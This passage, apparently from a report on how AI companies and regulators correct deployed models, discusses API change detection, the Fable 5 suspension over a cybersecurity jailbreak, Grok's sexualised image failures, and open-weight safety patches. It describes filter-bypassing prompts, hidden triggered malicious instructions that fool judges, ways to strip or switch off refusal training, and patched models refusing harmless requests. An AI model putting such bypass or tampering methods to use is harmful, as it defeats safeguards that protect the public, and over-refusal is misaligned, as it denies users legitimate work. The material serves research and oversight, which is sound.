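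Chauvin and colleagues used this measure to monitor 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They had no confirmed record of changes to check against, so to avoid false alarms they counted only gaps far outside a service's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. When they asked four companies about the earlier cases, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

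In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Adapters were much harder to detect because, after one step, they had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning had. The method also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, revealed log probabilities.

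In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that last requirement by looking for inputs where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On one of these "border inputs" it switches between two, and a tiny change in the weights can make it consistently give just one of them.

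If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time on a border input, three replies to that input will all match a quarter of the time by chance, so a match on one input doesn't show that the model has changed. The chance of this happening on all five border inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues used five inputs with three replies each, and compared the results with 50 earlier replies per input. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 a year per service.

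Tests like these are a good way to catch a company that swaps its model for everyone, but they would almost certainly have missed Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier flagged requests such as those for help with a pretraining pipeline. It would not have flagged the letter "x", so the model would have replied as usual.

### Changes that affect only some requests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a company alters its answers to only some requests. The service gives an altered answer to prompt x with probability q(x) and an honest one otherwise. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores all the answers by how unlikely their words are under that copy and records where the service's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks spread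 evenly between 0 and 1 if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch if the service is altering answers.

This test works with ordinary questions, so a company can't easily recognise the tester and behave well only for them. It beat two earlier methods at detecting compressed, fine-tuned, jailbroken and replaced models. But it requires a trusted copy of the model, which limits it to open-weight models, and only Anthropic has a trusted copy of Fable 5.

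There is also a mathematical limit on what any test of answers can achieve. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, define ε as the average difference between the answers of the original and altered systems on the tester's questions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. They prove that with N questions, no test can raise an alarm on the altered system more often than on the original by a margin greater than

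N × ε

With random traffic, Fable 5's ε could be at most 0.0003, since 99.97% of answers were unaffected. A test with 1,000 random questions and a 5% false alarm rate would therefore detect the safeguard at most 35% of the time. If none of the questions triggered the safeguard, ε would be 0 and asking more such questions wouldn't help. Choosing relevant questions works because it makes ε larger.

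Su and colleagues also built an example by adding to a model's prompt a malicious instruction that applied only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary test questions, the altered system always made the same decisions as the original. On 58 questions containing the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful.

A simple rule-based checker accepted 88.6% of altered outputs, and a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 94.1%. The paper concludes that stronger judges are worse at spotting tampering, but this overstates the result. GPT-5-nano also accepted more outputs from the untouched system, and a third judge, between the two in strength, separated altered from untouched outputs slightly better than either. A later test is more telling. When asked to look for signs of tampering, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0% of the untouched outputs and 52.6% of those produced with an altered prompt,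 so its flags were useless for telling them apart.

The recommended alternative is to compare hashes of the system's components with a declared list. This caught every change to a listed component, however rarely the change affected the answers. It missed an instruction hidden in an unlisted component, so a company could conceal a safeguard by leaving the component that contains it off the list.

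Outsiders learned about Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic had described them in the system card. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to pledge to prominently disclose every intervention that alters answers to selected requests. It also wants them to publish standards for the whole deployed system as well as the model. An employee who discovered a hidden intervention could then point to a public promise. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

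## Corrections demanded by governments: Claude Fable 5 and Grok's image editing

The US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline the day after the company recorded its retreat from the model's hidden safeguards. Officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Earlier in 2026, regulators in Britain, the EU and Canada had pressed X and its sister company xAI because Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. The companies responded to both demands mostly with runtime patches. But the US government could force Fable 5 offline within hours, while Canada's privacy regulator could only recommend that X and xAI suspend Grok's image tool, and they declined.

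### Fable 5's suspension and return

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. The government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check nationality.

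According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

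The company also objected to the standard the decision implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

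The government never published the evidence threshold it applied or the test Anthropic had to pass before it would lift the controls. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new safeguards were enough to end the suspension, or whether Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation also mattered. The order itself is known mainly through Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* lists Anthropic's statement as its source and marks it "Non-official".

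### How the classifier and the fallback work

Anthropic's main technical correction was a new classifier, trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 already had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When any of these classifiers flags a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead and the user gets a notice.

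The classifiers deliberately catch some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To see why a margin helps, suppose (with invented numbers) that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 for danger, and that harmful ones normally score 0.8 or more. An attacker's unusual wording might lower a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A blocking threshold of 0.8 would miss that request, but a threshold of 0.4 would catch it. The same trick could still get a milder request past the lower threshold by reducing its score from 0.5 to 0.2, but the attacker would gain much less.

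A jailbreak, or technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can succeed without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor, and distinguishes them from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a range of them. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. In its view, Amazon's technique had reached only routine defensive work that the safeguards were blocking as a precaution.

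The new classifier again blocked a wider range of requests. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't say how much more often.

The choice of fallback makes the correction look odd, because the blocked requests would now go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of them. But if Anthropic was right that Fable 5 was no better at finding these vulnerabilities, the new classifier probably took little away from attackers. It would have mattered more if Fable 5's help was better.

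### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier flags 10,098 requests, and only 99 of them are harmful. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

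99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about one in 102. The deciding factor is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,900 true flags and 9,900 false ones, and half of its flags would be right. With only 100 harmful requests, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.01% to do as well.

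At these rates, a developer who refused every flagged request would turn away 9,999 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones. A fallback is attractive because the people who sent the harmless requests still get an answer from a capable model. Developers also shouldn't ban people automatically after one flag, since almost all of those banned would be innocent. A flag is much better evidence when it comes from an account that already looks suspicious, because the base rate of harmful requests is higher among such accounts.

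At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is a stricter target than it may seem, because a session can contain many requests. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and 20 requests, that comes to 18%. It stays below 5% only if f is no higher than about 0.26%. The formula assumes that false flags occur independently, but they cluster among people who work on security or biology. A low average could hide a high rate for a programmer who spends all day debugging. Anthropic's 5% figure also predates the June classifier, and the company did not update it when Fable 5 returned.

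### What a 99% block rate covers

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't measure protection against other techniques.

Suppose that 60% of bypass attempts use the reported technique, that the classifier blocks 99% of those, and that it blocks 70% of attempts by other methods. Its overall block rate is

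0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.874

Attackers will then learn that the reported technique no longer works. If its share drops to 10%, the overall rate becomes

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.729

The classifier hasn't changed, yet more than twice as many attempts succeed. To find out how well a correction generalises, a developer has to test it on techniques that weren't used to train it.

The number of tests matters too, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made. A classifier that misses 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of blocking 300 in a row, so a tester needs roughly 300 attempts with no misses to be reasonably confident that the block rate is above 99%. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Anthropic partly guards against this by keeping all Fable 5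 traffic for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests.

Before launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A pre-launch bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. These results were compatible with Amazon's finding, because a narrow technique can get through safeguards that stop many known attacks. Anthropic has since opened another programme, on the platform HackerOne, for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

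The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Government testing is a better check than testing by the developer alone, but Anthropic gave no scores from CAISI's tests. The praise covered both versions, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

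### One model under different safeguards

Like their 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with all its safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. It also planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. In the notation used earlier, there is one θ and at least three versions of φ.

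A runtime patch suits this arrangement. Anthropic can lift the classifier for a security firm that needs to study exploits, without training a second model. If Anthropic had removed the same knowledge from the weights, the firm would have lost it too. The drawback is that anyone who gets the right kind of account can still use the dangerous ability. A criminal who took over a Mythos 5 account wouldn't need to jailbreak the cybersecurity classifier.

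This may help to explain why the export order covered Mythos 5, even though the reported bypass concerned safeguards that Mythos 5's customers didn't have. Because the main protection for Mythos 5 was the choice of customers, it is also less surprising that the government let some US organisations resume using it before it let the public resume using the more restricted version.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on its API under the undated name claude-fable-5 and announced the new classifier without a version number. A programmer whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 in July therefore could not easily tell whether the June correction had caused the fallback.

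### How Grok's image editing went wrong

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), users can also reach the same Grok image tools in several ways, through the public @Grok account, the Grok chat built into X, or the standalone app and website. Other people can see an image made in the chat or the standalone version only if the user shares a link to it.

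On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures in X, including pictures of other people. Users soon found prompts that got past Grok's filters, and it generated sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian regulator didn't endorse a specific total, but noted that the companies had not denied that such images were present.

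xAI already had classifiers for requests and for generated images, some of which looked for keywords such as "child". Its privacy assessment had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It had not assessed the @Grok account separately, because in its view the account was only another way to reach features that already existed. The regulator disagreed, and it seems right to have done so. An image that Grok posts in a public thread can do far more harm than the same image in a private chat, even if the same model made both.

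X had left a similar gap in Europe, where large platforms must regularly assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### What regulators asked for and what xAI changed

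Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. Ofcom later confirmed that X had replied on time, but declined to release the reply. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, tried to prevent them and removed them quickly.

Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether X had sent the required risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. All three investigations were about whether X or xAI had complied with general duties. When opening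 them, none of the regulators said publicly how well a corrected Grok would have to perform.

The companies had by then started adding restrictions. The dates below are the ones they gave the Canadian regulator:

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok account |
| 8 January | Image generation only for paying X subscribers | @Grok account |
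| 14 January | Same block on sexualised deepfakes | Grok chat in X and standalone Grok |
| By June | No images or videos for free users in the "Imagine" tab | Standalone Grok |

xAI also refined its classifiers, and later added safeguards to recognise requests to remove clothing and to detect images of minors. All of these look like runtime patches or limits on access. The Canadian findings mention no retraining of the image model itself, so the model may well have kept the ability to make the forbidden images.

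The first patch covered only the account that posted in public, which was a sensible place to start but left the other two routes without the new block for six days. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make images in the standalone app without paying. Charging for access reduced the number of people who could make images and made them easier to identify, but it did little to address the fault, because a paying user could still ask for the same images.

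On 14 January, X announced the wider restrictions, which it said would stop Grok from undressing images of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The promise applied in places where such images were illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). xAI told the Canadian regulator that the measures covered all users, but this may have meant all subscription levels rather than all locations. If the block depended on location, a test showing that it worked in London would prove little about whether it worked elsewhere.

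### What later tests found

Some evidence suggests that the early restrictions helped. The nonprofit AI Forensics, whose results the Canadian regulator cites, analysed over 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half contained people in minimal clothing. In a second sample, from 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. That sample came after the restrictions on @Grok and largely before those on the other two routes, so the @Grok restrictions probably contributed to the fall. Publicity and changes in what users asked for could also have contributed.

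*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported another analysis from mid-January, which was much less encouraging. A think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they may describe different parts of the service.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the correction by asking Grok for sexualised images of people and telling it that the subjects did not consent. They used photos of themselves and each other in ordinary clothes. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Musk’s promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters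 had warned Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to humiliate the person.

A second round produced 29 images from 43 requests, as Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports. The success rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, a drop of 14 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

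√(0.82 × 0.18 / 55 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 43) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 points, so chance could explain the drop. It is much harder to explain away the high rate in both rounds. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, which suggests that xAI could have built a better filter with existing methods.

Reuters did find that Grok's public X account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The patch had worked much better there than in private conversations with the chatbot.

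In March, X told the Canadian regulator that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator pointed out that X had not given the original total. If the starting point was the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million images in 11 days, half would still be more than 130,000 a day. xAI gave no figures for how well its measures had worked on standalone Grok. It had also told the regulator that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made there.

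Blocking new images also doesn't remove existing ones. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected US politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had begun searching social media for images that broke its rules, rather than only waiting for reports.

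### Where the Grok cases stand

In findings published on 11 June, the Canadian regulator concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. It also criticised them for introducing the main technical measures more than ten days after starting their crisis protocol. It recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient.

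The companies disagreed with the findings and said a suspension was not warranted. They did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence of how well the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved. The regulator accepted that the new safeguards were an improvement but said the companies had not shown that they worked, so it left the complaint unresolved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that the commissioner cannot issue orders. He has asked for the power to do so and to impose fines.

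Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It had reached no decision on X when it updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, and it planned another update before the end of the year. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but the fix shows how quickly a company can respond when a regulator identifies a specific problem.

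Britain's Online Safety Act also doesn't cover much of standalone Grok. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with other users, if the chatbot searches the internet to make them, or if they are pornographic. Ofcom's main case therefore concerns the public platform, where the patch worked best. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, which includes Grok's safeguards.

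The European Commission's case was still undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle. She worries that if regulators can't secure meaningful consequences in a case about child sexual abuse material, they will struggle with more contested harms. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, but she doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones.

Some victims have gone to court. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes claims by several people that Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children. According to Clubic, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing.

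### Who tested the corrections, and against what

Fable 5's correction had the stronger official check. CAISI could test the safeguards before the model returned to public use, whereas xAI added its restrictions to a service that people were already using. Canada's regulator based its findings on the companies' written statements and public information, and reported no tests of its own. The most informative evidence came from Reuters and AI Forensics, which had no special access and no power to make xAI act on the results.

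The public knows much more about how Grok's correction failed than about how Fable 5's succeeded. Reuters gave the number of requests, the number of images and the kind of warning its reporters used, so another team could run a similar test. Anthropic gave a percentage but not the number of attempts. There are good reasons to keep a working cyberattack technique secret, but publishing the number of attempts and the rate of false positives would reveal very little to an attacker.

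No government in either case published in advance what would count as a successful correction. Anthropic is trying to fill part of this gap by drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a way to score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. A shared scale could help a government decide whether a suspension is proportionate, but it doesn't specify how well a correction must work before the suspension ends.

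Anthropic also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and to give them new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments should make a future dispute less abrupt than the one in June, although they are voluntary and don't require anyone to publish the results.

The Canadian regulator came closest to setting a condition when it recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient. But it gave no pass mark, and one would be hard to choose. A team could send 300 forbidden requests through each of Grok's three routes and require that none succeed, which would be fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. But if users made 100,000 such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would still produce 1,000 images a day. A reasonable pass mark therefore depends on how many forbidden requests users make, and xAI would first need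 a reliable way to count abusive requests and images on standalone Grok.

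## Open-weight models: small patches that anyone can remove

The US government could force Fable 5 offline within hours because Anthropic controlled access to it. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, gives up that control on release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one, but existing copies would keep working and people could keep sharing them.

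OpenAI also couldn't see who had installed the correction. A download count doesn't show whether anyone runs the file, and many people use variants that others have modified. Each user of an open-weight model can therefore install a correction or ignore it. Two recent methods try to make installing one as easy as possible.

### A safety patch of 4.71 MB

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), from IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposes safety policy patching as a way to give customers quick fixes between major releases. A model turns each input token into a vector, or list of numbers, before its first layer. The patch is 50 extra vectors that go in front of the input. For Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's weight count. The model's weights don't change, so this is a runtime patch.

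The patch is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the full model. The numbers alone would fit in less than 1 MB, so the package presumably includes other files. On a typical connection, the patch downloads in under a second and the model in about 19 minutes.

Training a patch requires a safer reference model. It can come from a different model family, and the developer needs only its answers:

1. The reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the 50 vectors so that the patched model imitates those answers.
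2. For each prompt, the developer pairs a safe answer from the reference model with an unsafe one from the unpatched model. Pairs that differ too little, or whose better answer is still unsafe, are thrown out.
3. Further training, called direct preference optimisation, makes the safe answers more likely relative to the unsafe ones.

The third step minimises

loss = −log σ(β × r)

where β is a constant, here 0.1. To get r, take the factor by which the patch multiplies the safe answer's probability, take the same factor for the unsafe answer, and subtract the logarithm of the second from that of the first. A patch that changes nothing has r = 0 and a loss of 0.693. If a patch doubles the safe answer's probability and halves the unsafe one's, r is log 2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. With imitation alone, toxicity stayed close to its original level, while preference training alone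 reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

### What the patch fixed and what it cost

To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues generated 25 answers to each of a set of prompts known to provoke offensive text. With the patch, the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer fell from 99.2% to 12.5% on Llama-2, from 98.3% to 45.8% on Llama-3 and from 96.7% to 12.5% on Aya-23. With a short written instruction to be safe, the share stayed above 80% on all three. On a general knowledge test, the patch lowered the Llama models' scores by less than a point, but Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The Llama-2 result may overstate the patch's effect, because a toxicity patch for the same model left the rate at 43% in the paper's experiment on combining patches. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

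The bias patch was meant to stop models from assuming a person's gender. It cut the share of Vicuna-13B's answers containing gendered words from 33% to zero. But a measure of the model's underlying preference between male and female words fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model scored 0.14. The patch did better on the smaller Vicuna-7B, where the preference fell from 0.64 to 0.26, but the published examples are odd. Asked to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched model described both friends as "very social and outgoing" and continued in almost the same words.

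In what looks like the best result, the patch reduced the share of unsafe answers to 320 harmful requests from about 70% to zero on three models. The paper reports no test of whether the patched models still answered harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also have scored zero. The predictability of the patched models' answers matched that of the reference models' to four decimal places, which would happen if both kept repeating the same refusal.

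Patches also combined badly. Averaging the toxicity and bias patches brought the toxic rate back to 100%. Training a second patch to run alongside the first left the rate at 83%, and retraining a single patch on both problems left it at 58%. After a third problem was added, every method tried left the toxic rate at 85% or higher. The paper's conclusion that patches combine by "simple concatenation" is hard to reconcile with these results. A developer who shipped a new patch each month might undo earlier fixes.

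A user can undo the patch completely by leaving out the 50 vectors. The patch is harder to inspect than Codex's goblin instruction, which anyone could read. Its vectors don't correspond to words, so the only way to find out what it does is to test it.

### One adapter for many variants

Organisations often download a variant of an open-weight model that someone else has fine-tuned for a task such as writing code. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) try to restore the effects of that training with a correction that they calculate once from the original model and then attach to any of its variants.

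They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record the activations at the end of each prompt. At each layer they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, as in the recipe for a steering vector, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. They then calculate a change to some of the layer's weight matrices:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

For any input, this adds λ times the part of the matrix's output that points along v. Suppose that the output is (3, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 0.2. The output's score along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the change adds

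0.2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.312, 0.416)

The new output is (3.312, 1.416), which scores 3.12 along v, 20% more than before. Because ΔW has rank one, it fits in the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which holds 8,192 numbers for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Like any LoRA adapter, it can be kept separate from the model's weights or merged into them.

Han and Takahashi tested twelve variants of two small models and eight variants of two larger ones on 15 public benchmarks. The overall score, out of 100, is the average of four scores: safety, resistance to misuse for cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The last two columns show how the adapter changed two of those four scores.

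| Model family | Original | Fine-tuned | With adapter | Safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | +8.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 | +3.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 52.8 | 46.7 | 47.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.5 | +5.6 | −7.6 |

On the small Llama variants, the adapter recovered about 55% of the overall loss and raised safety above the original model's level. On the small Qwen variants, fine-tuning had barely changed the average safety score but had made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The adapter improved the safety score but slightly increased those refusals. On the largest model, the extra refusals and a loss of general ability together slightly outweighed the gains in safety and resistance to cyber misuse.

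The averages also don't show that three of the eight small Llama variants did worse overall with the adapter, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of them, calculating v with a different set of harmless prompts turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5, so the choice of prompts matters a lot.

Differences this small are weak evidence. The three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them, and relying on a single judge could turn some of the measured safety gains into losses. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model. Han and Takahashi advise organisations with much at stake to test each variant with and without the adapter before deploying it. They also warn that someone could repurpose the adapter to weaken refusals, so they plan to release the adapters in stages.

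### Fine-tuning with an off switch

Both of these methods add a correction to a finished model. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune a model so that someone can later switch off the new behaviour without changing the weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning spreads a behaviour across many weights. If ΔW is the change it makes, the method replaces the fine-tuned weights with

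W = W₀ + M ⊙ ΔW

where W₀ is the original matrix and M is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some entries of ΔW and cancels the rest. Training reduces the number of ones for as long as the model still performs well enough. The behaviour then depends on a small part of the network. A second round of training finds 20 vectors that, when placed before the input, push the activations in that part back towards the original model's.

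The simplest behaviour was answering "I don't know" to everything. The four models did this at least 97.5% of the time, and at most 1% of the time with the 20 vectors in place. Refusing harmful requests was harder to switch off completely:

| Model | Original refusal rate | After fine-tuning and masking | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.0% | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 47.5% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
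| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 97.5% | 69.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.5% | 98.0% | 74.5% |

Vicuna returned to roughly its original rate, but Mistral went only about 40% of the way back. The third behaviour was writing like Shakespeare. Masking removed much of the style, and switching off the rest could damage other abilities. For example, DeepSeek's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.4% to 37.4%.

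A company that hosts its own model could use a switch like this to turn a behaviour off for one customer. On an open-weight model the switch is a liability, because anyone could use it to turn off a safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared masked models with ordinary fine-tuned ones in six cases, and each time the masked model ended up closer to its original. They recommend that developers who want safety training to last either leave it spread across the network or not publish the masked version. They released their code but not the vectors that switch behaviours off.

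### Leaving the patch out

Removing a detachable patch requires none of this research. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in August 2022 with software that included a separate filter to check finished images for sexual content. Users soon ran the generator without the filter. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

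Safety policy patches and detached safety adapters can both help a hospital or software company that wants a safer model, but neither stops a user who wants an unsafe one. A developer could merge an adapter into the weights before publishing them, so that users couldn't simply leave it out. But if an earlier version is already in circulation, anyone can still use it.

### How long safety training lasts

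Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the correction in the weights, but people with the weights can train it out. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstood nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted only tampering that reduced a model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

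Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so large size did not protect it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests, which fits the accidental losses Han and Takahashi found in some of their variants.

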